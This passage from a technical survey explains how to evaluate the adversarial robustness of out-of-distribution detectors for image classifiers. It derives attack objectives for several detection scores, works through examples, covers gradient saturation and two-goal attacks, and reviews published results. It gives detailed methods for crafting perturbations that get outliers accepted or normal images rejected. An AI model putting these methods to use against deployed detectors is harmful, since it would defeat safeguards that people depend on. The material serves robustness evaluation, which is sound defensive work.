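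Local search does miss stronger attacks in practice. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on robustly trained classifiers, using seven different step sizes. The classification loss tended to level off below what their own variant, which adapts the step size during the run, reached on the same networks. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, found the same problem with detection scores. They let an attacker rotate, shift, scale and shear an image of a house number, a search space of only five dimensions. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one parameter at a time, missed the best solution, but a method based on random sampling found it. A pixel attack on an image of the same size searches 3,072 dimensions, where sampling is much less practical.

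Whether own-score attacks are stronger in practice is therefore an empirical question. Tramèr and colleagues ask for an objective that is both consistent and easy to optimise, and recommend trying more than one optimiser on it. The argument also assumes that crossing the threshold is the attacker's only goal, which is false for an attacker who also wants a wrong label.

### The objective for each kind of detector

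In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) run PGD on the detection score of every detector they test. The table gives a suitable form of the score for several detectors. An OOD→ID attack increases this form of the score, and an ID→OOD attack decreases it. In the table, $m$ is the class with the largest logit, $u$ is the discriminator's output before the sigmoid, and $b$ is the background logit. The $d$ terms are distances in the network's feature space, defined below.

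| Detector | Quantity to differentiate | OOD→ID attack | ID→OOD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $z_m - \log\sum_{k\ne m} e^{z_k}$ | Raise one class above the rest | Bring the other classes level with the top one |
| Entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | Concentrate the probability | Spread the probability |
| Energy | $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | Raise the logits | Lower the logits |
| Discriminator | $u$ | Raise $u$ | Lower $u$ |
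| Background class, $s_1$ | $\log\sum_{k\le K} e^{z_k} - b$ | Raise the class logits relative to $b$ | Lower them relative to $b$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $-\min_k d_k$ | Move the features towards a class mean | Move them away from every class mean |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | $d_0 - \min_k d_k$ | Move towards a class mean relative to the overall mean | The reverse |

**Softmax scores.** Lyons Keenan and colleagues give pseudo-code for three kinds of detector in an appendix. For detectors that use the softmax output, their attack increases the following quantity on outliers and decreases it on normal images:

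$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

They describe this as lowering or raising the entropy, but the formula is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output, which also appears in the outlier-exposure loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy, the entropy and the MSP all order outputs by how far they are from uniform, but with three classes their orderings can differ. Suppose one perturbation of an outlier gives the output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another gives (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The second output has the higher MSP and the lower entropy, so an MSP detector and an entropy detector would both rate it as more in-distribution. The cross-entropy is 2.00 for the first output and 1.61 for the second, because the probability of 0.01 dominates the average. An attack that maximises the cross-entropy would therefore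 choose the first output, which an MSP detector with a threshold of 0.7 would reject.

The attack is therefore a proxy attack on an MSP detector, though often a close one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider it effective for scores that depend on how uniform the softmax output is. Its gradient also stays large when the classifier is very confident, which is useful in practice.

The maximum in the MSP can also cause PGD to miss the best attack on an outlier, because PGD raises whichever class currently has the highest probability. If that is "truck", at 0.30, the search may end at 0.60 for "truck" when it could have reached 0.90 for "automobile". An attacker can avoid this by running one search per class and keeping the best result, since the highest reachable MSP is the highest probability that any single class can reach. Croce and Hein do something similar for labels, with separate searches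 towards nine wrong classes. Separate searches don't help with a normal image, where the attacker has to bring all the classes down to a low probability at once.

**Energy.** The gradient of the energy score is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. The cross-entropy objective above equals the energy score minus the mean logit, so it misses some attacks on an energy detector, such as raising every logit by the same amount. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their robustly trained classifier, HALO, with several scores, including energy, and their general set-up uses the entropy-style attack for all of them. With the energy score, AUROC averaged 78.17% under ID→OOD attacks and 79.96% under OOD→ID attacks across six sets of outliers. An attack on the energy score itself might lower both figures.

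**Discriminators and background classes.** The published attacks on these detectors do target the detector's own score. ATD, the detector of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, has a discriminator whose output $D$ runs from 0 for outliers to 1 for normal images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attack it by increasing the binary cross-entropy between $D$ and the true label. This loss is $-\log(1-D)$ for an outlier and $-\log D$ for a normal image, so increasing it raises $D$ on outliers and lowers $D$ on normal images.

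ATOM is a classifier with a background class, and it flags inputs to which it assigns too much background probability, so its score is $s_1 = 1 - p_{K+1}$. Its attack increases $-\log p_{K+1}$ on outliers and decreases it on normal images. This quantity equals $-\log(1 - s_1)$, which strictly increases with $s_1$, so the attack targets the detector's own score. The same attack would be a proxy if the detector used $s_2$, the highest probability among the real classes. An attack on that score would have to raise $\log s_2 = z_m - \log(\sum_{k\le K} e^{z_k} + e^b)$ on outliers, which depends on how much one real class dominates the others as well as on how low the background logit $b$ is.

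**Mahalanobis distance.** Some detectors ignore the logits and measure distances between feature vectors. Let $h(x)$ be the output of the layer before the logits. The detector computes the mean $\mu_k$ of these features for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$ is

$$d_k(x) = (h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k)$$

The Mahalanobis score is $-\min_k d_k$, where $d_k$ is the distance from the input's features to the mean of class $k$, so an input close to any class mean counts as in-distribution. The relative version subtracts $d_0$, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class, from every $d_k$. An attack on either score backpropagates through the distance calculation and the network to the pixels. If the attack has the wrong sign, it makes outliers easier to detect and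 the detector looks robust. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) treats high scores as indicating outliers in its text and figures, but its formula for the Mahalanobis score gives outliers low scores.

An attack on the softmax output has no direct influence on these distances. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy attack would need changes for the relative Mahalanobis distance, and that without them it may overestimate robustness. They did not build the modified attack because the existing one already reduced the AUROC considerably. For HALO with the relative distance, the AUROC fell from 83.23% to 69.65% under ID→OOD attacks and to 74.39% under OOD→ID attacks. These results show that the detector is vulnerable, but they don't allow a fair comparison with other detectors. Under OOD→ID attacks, the AUROC fell by 8.8 points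 with the relative distance and by 11.2 points with HALO's default score, a generalised entropy, but this comparison favours the relative distance because the attack suits the default score much better.

**Scores that are hard to differentiate.** Some detectors contain a step that has no useful derivative, or whose derivative takes a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard remedy of running the real detector on the forward pass and replacing that step with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. In a recent example from *TriScore*, the attack differentiates the energy part of the score exactly but treats the denominator of another part as a constant. Before attacking, the evaluators checked that their differentiable version reproduced the deployed detector's scores on clean data.

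### Own-score attacks on large vision models

Fort applied own-score attacks to detectors that were among the strongest available at the time. Most used a Vision Transformer, a large network that had been pretrained on a broad image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images served as near outliers. Another detector used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. This detector's score is the image's best match with the names of the in-distribution classes minus its best match with the names of the outlier classes. Fort differentiated each detector's score and took 30 sign steps on 128 outliers, leaving the normal images unchanged. The table gives AUROC before the attack and at a perturbation of 1/255.

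| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP text matching | 94.68% | below 10% |

The attack can also make a normal image score like an outlier. A change too small to notice moved a photograph of a crab from a Mahalanobis distance of about 1,000, typical for normal images, to about 2,800, typical for outliers.

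Fort also attacked an ensemble that averages the scores of two networks, by differentiating the average. After the attack, the ensemble's AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance was 68.67%, compared with 56.14% and 54.94% for the two networks alone. With the relative distance, it was 78.64%, compared with 69.82% and 68.53%.

Fort concludes that ensembles and the relative distance make detectors more robust. These figures can overstate robustness but not understate it, and the attack does not seem to have been very strong. It had no projection step. Fort let the perturbation grow and recorded the score when the largest pixel change reached 1/255. With steps of 0.0003, that can happen after about 13 steps, and the attack takes no further steps to improve the perturbation at that size. The relative distance may appear more robust partly because it is harder to optimise in so few steps.

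The advantage also depends on the setting. With house numbers as outliers, the AUROC after the attack was 34.47% for the Mahalanobis distance and 43.22% for the relative one, a much smaller gap. The resolution of the attack mattered even more. The network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images and attacked the resulting 442,368 pixel values. When the attack instead changed the original 3,072 values and differentiated through the enlargement, the AUROC stayed at 93.11% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.13% for the relative one. An attacker who can alter only the original file is limited to this weaker attack, so a budget of 1/255 means little unless one also knows whether it applies before or after the enlargement.

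### A worked attack

A classifier with two real classes and a background class receives an outlier. The class logits are 1 and 0, and the background logit is 2. The background class gets most of the probability, and the detection score is

$$s_1 = \frac{e^1 + e^0}{e^1 + e^0 + e^2} \approx 0.33$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects the input.

Suppose the input has two coordinates, the attacker can change each by up to 1, and the logits are linear, so their gradients are constant. The gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ for the two class logits and $(0.2, -1)$ for the background logit.

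One proxy attack increases the class margin $z_1 - z_2$ to make the classifier confident. The margin's gradient is $(1, 0) - (0, 0.5) = (1, -0.5)$, so a sign step of size 1 adds 1 to the first coordinate and subtracts 1 from the second. The margin grows from 1 to 2.5. But subtracting from the second coordinate also raises the background logit from 2 to 3.2, and the score falls to 0.25, which makes the outlier easier to detect.

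The own-score attack increases the log-odds of $s_1$, which equal the energy score of the class logits minus the background logit. The gradient of the energy score weights the two class gradients by their shares of the real-class probability, 0.73 and 0.27:

$$0.73\,(1, 0) + 0.27\,(0, 0.5) - (0.2, -1) \approx (0.53, 1.13)$$

Both components are positive, so the attack adds 1 to each coordinate and the score rises to 0.73.

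| Objective | Step | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $b$ | $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Raise the class margin | (+, −) | 2 | −0.5 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Lower the background logit | (−, +) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Raise the detection score | (+, +) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |

A proxy attack that lowers only the background logit also gets the input accepted. But it ignores the large gain in $z_1$, so it moves the first coordinate the wrong way, and it would fail at a threshold of 0.6.

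In this example the own-score attack finds the exact optimum. With linear logits, the log-odds are a convex function of the perturbation, so their maximum lies at one of the four corners of the budget. The remaining corner, (−, −), gives 0.09. If the input were a normal image, the own-score attack would move it to that corner to get it rejected. In a real network the gradients change as the input moves, and the first step may not point to the best corner.

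### Equivalent scores with different gradients

The score $s_1$ and its log-odds $u$ have the same worst case, but their gradients differ by a factor:

$$\nabla_x s_1 = s_1(1-s_1)\,\nabla_x u$$

In the worked example this factor is about 0.22. If the background logit were 30 instead of 2, $s_1$ and the factor would both be about $3.5 \times 10^{-13}$. The probability would then be saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that it hardly changes with the logits. The gradient of the log-odds would still be $(0.53, 1.13)$.

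An attack that takes steps proportional to the gradient would barely move when it uses $s_1$. Sign steps remove the problem in exact arithmetic, since multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any component. PGD with sign steps would therefore follow the same path on $s_1$ and $u$ from the same starting point.

Sign steps fail when rounding makes the gradient exactly zero. Near 1, a 32-bit number cannot represent differences much smaller than $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so if a normal image's log-odds exceed about 17, the program stores its probability as exactly 1. A derivative computed as $s_1(1-s_1)$ is then zero, as is its sign, so the step leaves the pixels unchanged. The log-odds limit is about 8 for 16-bit numbers and about 37 for 64-bit numbers.

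Researchers found this failure in attacks on classifiers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) examined a defence called distillation, which produced networks with very large logits. Existing attacks, including the one-step sign attack, failed on these networks because the gradients were almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax stopped the gradients from vanishing. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) found a similar problem with a defence that deliberately saturated the network, and a more stable gradient estimate made the sign attack work again. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective until they rescaled the logits, although rescaling does not change the classifier's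 predicted labels.

These results carry over directly to MSP detectors. If the classifier labels a normal image correctly, the logarithm of its MSP is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. An ID→OOD attack that lowers the log of the MSP therefore has the same vanishing gradient. The logarithm does not cure it:

$$\nabla_x \log p_m = \sum_{k\ne m} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_m - \nabla_x z_k)$$

The weights $p_k$ add up to $1-p_m$, which is close to zero for a confident prediction. Using the log-odds of the MSP, as in the earlier table, divides the weights by $1-p_m$, so they add up to 1.

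Rescaling the logits is less suitable for a detector than for a classifier because it can change the ranking of inputs. For example, the outputs (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) have MSPs of 0.50 and 0.52, but dividing all logits by 10 changes these to 0.37 and 0.35, which reverses the order. An attack on the rescaled score is therefore a proxy attack, whereas the log-odds keep the detector's ranking. For a binary discriminator, dividing $u$ by a positive constant preserves the order, so it is harmless.

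The choice of logarithm matters for discriminators too. For an outlier with $u = -20$, the discriminator's output is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The attack on ATD increases $-\log(1-D)$, whose gradient, $D\,\nabla_x u$, is therefore tiny. Increasing $\log D$ instead gives $(1-D)\,\nabla_x u$, which is almost the full gradient of $u$. With exact sign steps, the two objectives give the same attack because both increase strictly with $D$. But the ATD objective has its smallest gradients on the outliers that the discriminator rejects most confidently, which need the largest increase in $u$ to be accepted. The ATOM attack has the same weakness on outliers but not on normal images, because the gradient of $-\log p_{K+1}$ is $s_1 \nabla_x u$ whether the attack raises or lowers that loss.

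Rounding can also leave a gradient that is nonzero but points the wrong way. In the worked example with a background logit of 30, a program that differentiates $s_1 = 1 - p_{K+1}$ using 32-bit probabilities stores the background probability as exactly 1, so the derivative with respect to the background logit comes out as zero. The two class probabilities are tiny but not zero, so their contributions remain, and the result is a scaled-down gradient of the energy score alone. If the gradient of the background logit were $(1, -1)$, the correct direction would be (−, +), but the program would take a full-size sign step in the direction (+, +).

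Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse floating-point errors in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. They bound the rounding error by $2^{-10}$, $2^{-23}$ and $2^{-52}$ for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, and compare it with the size of the gradient component that drives the attack. When that component underflows to zero, the relative error is 100%. To reduce the error, they divide the logits by the current gap between the two largest, multiply them by a chosen constant, and treat the gap as fixed when differentiating. They designed this method for attacks on labels, and it removes the logits' original scale, which a detector's score may depend on.

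For a detector with a background class, the log-odds avoid most of these problems if the program computes them from the logits, as $\log\sum_k e^{z_k} - b$. Subtracting the largest class logit before taking exponentials, and adding it back after taking the log, prevents overflow. Computing the log-odds from a stored probability does not help, because rounding the probability to 1 loses the information required for the attack.

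## Checking that the attack is strong enough

A detector can keep a high AUROC under attack either because no allowed perturbation moves its score far or because the attack failed to find the perturbations that do. The AUROC alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an evaluation also needs evidence that its attack was strong. If PGD reached the exact optimum, no objective would give a stronger attack than the detector's own score. But PGD can stop well short of that optimum, and the choice of objective can change the AUROC by tens of points.

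### Early attacks with classification losses

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, made an early systematic study of attacks that start from outliers. They ran PGD on a classification loss to make the classifier give each outlier a chosen label with high confidence. One version of the loss used the cross-entropy for the chosen class, and another used the gap between that class's logit and the largest other logit. The detectors they tested accept inputs that the classifier labels confidently, so they expected a confident label to get the outlier past the detector too.

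The experiment covered two CIFAR-10 detectors. The first, ODIN (Liang et al.), changes the input slightly to raise the probability of the top class, divides the logits by a large temperature, and uses the highest resulting probability as its score. The second was a confidence-calibrated classifier, which learns to give nearly uniform outputs on synthetic outliers. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of normal images. The attack took 100 PGD steps on the cross-entropy for a random class. The table gives the percentage of attacked outliers that each detector accepted.

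| Source of outliers | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of every set, so its defence clearly failed. Even so, the attack was only a proxy. At the temperature of 1,000 used here, the highest probability is approximately

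$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_m-\bar z}{1000}\right)$$

where $z_m$ is the largest logit and $\bar z$ the average logit. ODIN therefore ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average, whereas the cross-entropy depends mostly on the strongest rivals of the chosen class. An attack on ODIN's own score might get more outliers accepted at 8/255. The row for noise is also less reassuring than it looks, because the same attack got nearly all the noise past ODIN when Sehwag and colleagues used a different network.

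The calibrated classifier looks much more robust, but doubling the attack's budget hardly changed its results. Sehwag and colleagues then removed the limit on the budget, and the share of accepted outliers still did not approach 100%. The true worst case without a limit is 100%, because an attacker can replace any outlier with a CIFAR-10 photograph that the detector accepts, and it accepts 95% of those. The attack must have failed to find such images, so the figures of around 47% are weak evidence of how robust this detector is. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients carried too little information for PGD to follow.

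The choice of target class can also make an attack look weak. One test without a detector used a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained on normal images at 8/255. An attack aimed at a random class succeeded on 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet photographs and 87.9% of noise images, so the training had protected outliers far less than normal images. When the attack aimed for each image's least likely class instead, success on noise fell to 7.1%. An attacker who only wants an outlier accepted can pick whichever class is easiest, so a test with a fixed class underestimates that attacker.

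The same caution applies to adversarial training with a background class, the defence Sehwag and colleagues proposed. Training with 5,000 ImageNet photographs as outliers cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet from 44.9% to 7.4%. But an attack counted as a success only if the model assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class, so the 7.4% may leave out outliers that the model assigned to some other non-background class.

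### The effect of the target, the budget and the steps

Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-tested earlier defences by running PGD on the detection score, which they call an end-to-end attack. One of the defences was OSAD, which trains adversarially on normal images and adds denoising layers and extra training tasks, such as reconstructing a clean image from an attacked one. OSAD's original evaluation attacked the classifier and then measured how well the detector worked.

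The re-test directly compares the two targets. The table shows OSAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of outliers. The score comes from OpenMax, which recalibrates the logits with a statistical model fitted to each class.

| Quantity attacked | Images changed | Budget | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | none | 82.7% |
| Classification loss | Normal | 8/255 | 81.3% |
| Detection score | Normal | 4/255 | 69.6% |
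| Detection score | Normal | 8/255 | 54.4% |
| Detection score | Both | 4/255 | 53.5% |
| Detection score | Both | 8/255 | 25.1% |

At 8/255, the classification attack lowered the AUROC by 1.4 points and the attack on the detector lowered it by 28.3. Even with half that budget, the attack on the detector lowered the AUROC far more than the classification attack did at 8/255. OSAD's classification accuracy, however, was lower under the classification attack (41.9%) than under the attack on the detector (77.7%). A test of one component therefore gives little information about the other.

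With the target fixed, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 caused a further drop of 15.2 points. Changing the outliers as well as the normal images caused another drop of 29.3 points at 8/255. The number of steps mattered much less. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 PGD steps and found that 10 were enough for OSAD, though their own detector, ATD, needed 50. They also ran AutoAttack, which tries four different attacks and keeps the most damaging result. ATD's AUROC with both normal images and outliers attacked fell only from 69.3% to 68.8%.

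Azizmalayeri and colleagues' main finding, that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing, depends on the size of the attack and on whether it changes both the normal images and the outliers. On CIFAR-10, every earlier method fell below 50% when the attack changed both at 8/255, but several stayed above 50% when it changed only one. The best of these combined OpenMax with HAT, a variant of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on clean images. It scored 61.3% with the normal images attacked, 64.8% with the outliers attacked and 41.5% with both. At 4/255, it scored 63.3% with both attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider changing only one of the two the more reasonable test in practice.

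All the defences were trained at an attack budget of 8/255 before being tested. ALOE was originally demonstrated at 1/255, so a poor result at 8/255 does not contradict its original claim. The classification attack on OSAD, by contrast, never tested the claim of robust detection at any budget.

### Classification attacks can raise or lower the score

A classification attack can push the detection score in the opposite direction from the one needed to test the detector.

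Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained classifier. They attacked only the classifier and measured how well the detectors could tell the attacked images from clean ones. An attacked photograph of a horse therefore counts as an outlier in their AUROC, although elsewhere in this field it would still count as in-distribution. An AUROC below 50% means that attacked images mostly got higher scores than clean ones.

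The table covers four attacks. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and PGD takes many steps. The perturbation limit for both was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class. Masked PGD changes one small patch by any amount. For each attack, the table gives how often it changed the label, followed by the AUROC of three detectors, all in per cent.

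| Data and attack | Label changed | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 59.21 | 81.14 | 81.04 | 79.22 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 100 | 86.85 | 84.71 | 79.60 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.88 | 43.62 | 39.61 | 84.48 |
| CIFAR-10, masked PGD | 68.06 | 74.68 | 73.80 | 69.86 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 93.33 | 70.45 | 74.42 | 52.93 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 100 | 60.76 | 63.79 | 49.18 |
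| ImageNet, PGD | 99.97 | 4.08 | 0.12 | 99.95 |
| ImageNet, masked PGD | 98.48 | 22.21 | 10.64 | 89.98 |

DeepFool and PGD both changed nearly every predicted label, but they had opposite effects on the MSP. DeepFool stops near the boundary, where two classes are almost tied. A picture of a cat might end with a probability of 0.51 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat", so the MSP is low and the detector can flag the image. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so it tends to produce a confident wrong label and a high MSP.

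PGD happens to work well against the MSP when the attacker wants a wrong label to go unnoticed, but it is nearly useless as an ID→OOD attack. If an evaluator attacked the classifier with PGD and then compared the attacked images with real outliers, the AUROC could even rise.

With the Mahalanobis score, by contrast, PGD moved the ImageNet images so far from the class means in feature space that the detector separated them from clean images almost perfectly. Lorenz and colleagues connect this to how the distance accounts for the covariance of the features, but the attack was not designed to keep the distance small. In the tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.5% against outliers, and an attack on that score using normal images reduced it to 13.6%. The two studies use different networks and tasks, so their results are not directly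 comparable, but the second rules out any general claim that the Mahalanobis distance resists attacks.

Two classification attacks with the same name and budget can affect the score differently. Under PGD at 4/255 against a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the MSP's AUROC is 57.37% in *TriScore* and 4.08% in Lorenz and colleagues' results. Different network weights or PGD settings could explain the gap. When an attack changes the score only as a side effect, the evaluator has little control over how much it changes.

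Lorenz and colleagues propose a sequence of tests for detectors that starts with strong attacks on the classifier and ends with attacks adapted to the detector. They argue that every new detector should at least undergo the first, but they do not regard resistance to adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal of OOD detection. Their benchmark is a fair test against attackers who do not know that a detector is present. A detector that fails it has a problem, but even if it passes, an attacker who targets it may still fool it easily.

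### Attackers with two goals

Some attackers need a wrong label and an accepted input at the same time. An image with a wrong label does them no good if the detector flags it, and neither does an accepted image with the right label. The usual objective adds the two goals together:

$$J = L(x+\delta, y) + w\,S(x+\delta)$$

$L$ increases as the classifier's prediction moves away from the true label $y$, and $w$ sets the weight on the detection score. With $w=0$ this is an ordinary classification attack, and its success depends on the detection score the misclassified input happens to get. Increasing $w$ strengthens the attack up to a point, but a large value can weaken it.

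A small example shows why. Let $M$ be the largest wrong logit minus the true one, so the label is wrong when $M$ is positive. The detector accepts an image when $S$ is at least 0. A normal image starts with $M=-1$ and $S=1$, so the detector accepts it and its label is right. The attacker can move each of two coordinates by +1 or −1. Moving the first by +1 adds 2 to $M$ and subtracts 1 from $S$. Moving the second by +1 adds 0.5 to $M$ and subtracts 1.5 from $S$. Moving either by −1 has the opposite effect. The attacker maximises $M + wS$.

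| Weight $w$ | Best step | $M$ | $S$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (+, +) | 1.5 | −1.5 | Wrong label, rejected |
| 0.5 | (+, −) | 0.5 | 1.5 | Wrong label, accepted |
| 4 | (−, −) | −3.5 | 3.5 | Right label, accepted |

At $w=4$, the attacker gives up the large gain in $M$ from the first coordinate to make the detector more confident about an image it already accepted. The perturbation that succeeds at $w=0.5$ is still available, so the detector has not become more robust. The attack is now optimising the wrong balance of its two goals. A test of the combined attack therefore has to try several weights and count an image as lost if any of them works.

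Using cross-entropy for $L$ can make the problem worse, because its gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident of the right label, while the gradient of an energy score does not. The score can then dominate the first steps of the attack even at a modest $w$. The easiest way to raise the energy score of a clear picture of a cat is often to raise the logit for "cat", which makes the label harder to change later. The gradient of the difference between the logits, as in $M$, does not vanish when the classifier is confident.

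A weighted sum can also miss a solution at every weight. Suppose three perturbations give the pairs $(M,S)$ of (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (0.5, 0.5). Only the third succeeds. With $w=1$ their sums are 2, 2 and 1, and at any other positive weight, at least one of the failures still beats the success. A better objective is the smaller of the two margins:

$$J = \min\left(M(x+\delta),\; S(x+\delta)-\tau\right)$$

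If the maximum of the smaller margin is positive, the perturbation that reaches it meets both goals, and if the maximum is negative, no allowed perturbation meets both. In this example, maximizing the smaller margin selects the third perturbation. But PGD follows the gradient of only one margin at a time and may switch back and forth between them, so this objective is worth running alongside the weighted sums.

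Gursoy and Mansard developed *TriScore* to detect attacks by someone who ignores the detector. It combines an energy score with two other signals from the same classifier: how close the decision is to changing, and how much the class probabilities differ between the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. They tested it with ten attacks on the classifier alone. TriScore had the highest average AUROC of the 16 detectors they compared on all four networks, between 62.11% and 72.04%. They say it is not robust to an attacker who takes the detector into account.

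They also found that images optimised to fool only TriScore often fooled detectors based on the MSP, the energy score or the size of a gradient. This may be because the detectors share a classifier, so the same change to its logits can affect several scores at once. Combining signals helps when an attack happens not to fool one of them, but an attacker who knows the combination can search for a perturbation that fools them all.

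### Scores computed from perturbed inputs

Some detectors alter the input before scoring it. An own-score attack has to account for this alteration, or it will optimise a quantity that the detector never uses.

ODIN, described above, moves the input a little in the direction that raises its score. PRO does the reverse. Chen, Yeh and colleagues introduced it in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), and it searches around the input for the nearby image with the lowest score. If the search allows changes $\eta$ of up to $\rho$ per pixel value, the ideal version of the score is

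$$S_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\rho} S(x+\eta)$$

The idea is that a normal image should keep a high score under small changes and an outlier should lose it.

An attack on the plain score $S$ is a proxy here, because PGD on $S$ looks for one image with a high score, while the attacker needs an image whose neighbors within $\rho$ also score high. Suppose an outlier attack reaches an image with $S=0.9$, but the lowest score within $\rho$ of it is 0.4. PRO gives the image 0.4, and a threshold of 0.6 rejects it. A different perturbation might reach only $S=0.7$, but with no score below 0.65 within $\rho$, and PRO would accept that image.

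At each PGD step, the own-score attack runs the detector's search on the current image $x+\delta$ to find the altered image that the detector would score. It then updates $\delta$ using the gradient of $S$ at that altered image, ignoring how the alteration depends on $\delta$. If the search finds the exact minimum, Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut under its usual conditions. If the detector instead takes a fixed number of sign steps, the derivative of each sign is zero almost everywhere, so differentiating through the steps gives the same gradient. In both cases, each attack step requires several gradient computations instead of one.

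That gradient can still be misleading. A small change to the image may flip some signs in the detector's search and move the search to a different point, but the sign function's derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Restarts and a smooth approximation to the sign are sensible additions to the attack.

The inner search also affects the two directions of attack differently. To get an outlier accepted, the attacker has to raise the score of the whole neighbourhood, which is harder than raising one point. To get a normal image rejected, the attacker only needs a low score somewhere nearby, and the detector's own search will find it:

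$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\rho} S(x+\delta+\eta) = \min_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon+\rho} S(x+\zeta)$$

Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 gets the effect of 9/255 when the search radius is 1/255. The search also lowers the scores of clean images, which moves the threshold, so the net effect on errors has to be measured. But a test that attacks only outliers would miss attacks on in-distribution images, to which this design is most vulnerable.

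*TriScore* reports results for PRO under the ten attacks on the classifier, none of which differentiated through PRO's search. PRO's average AUROC was between 59.44% and 71.09%, depending on the network. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it had to flag between 72.79% and 84.23% of the clean ones. PRO therefore did not detect even these attacks very well, and the results do not bound how far an attack aimed at PRO could lower its performance.

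TriScore's own score is more complicated to attack. The part that measures closeness to a change of label divides a squared difference between logits by the squared size of that difference's gradient, so an exact attack needs second derivatives. The flip and the crop are simple to differentiate. The weights on the three signals also change during the attack, because the most unusual signal gets the most weight. If one signal exceeds its typical range by 1.2 units and the others are within theirs, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Once the attacker has brought that signal back into its range, each gets a third. An attack that froze the weights at their starting values would keep concentrating on that signal after its actual weight had fallen.

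Gursoy and Mansard suggest, as future work, a randomised or non-differentiable combination rule that gives attackers no clean gradient. That would make PGD harder to run, but it would not necessarily remove the perturbations that fool the detector. An attacker can replace a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation and average gradients over many random draws. Sehwag and colleagues used such averaging to make printed fake traffic signs work under varying light, angle and size, and one version produced the chosen label 95.2% of the time. PGD can be expected to do poorly against a detector that withholds useful gradients, whether or not the detector is robust.

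### An ordered check

The following order starts with the choices that can change a result most.

1. **Attack both directions.** Change the normal images alone, then the outliers alone, then both, and report all three. The weaker side depends on the score even when the network stays the same. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues got an AUROC of 44.8% for the MSP with normal images attacked and 17.2% with outliers attacked. For the Mahalanobis score the figures were 13.6% and 49.5%. A test in one direction would have made one of the scores look much safer than it is.

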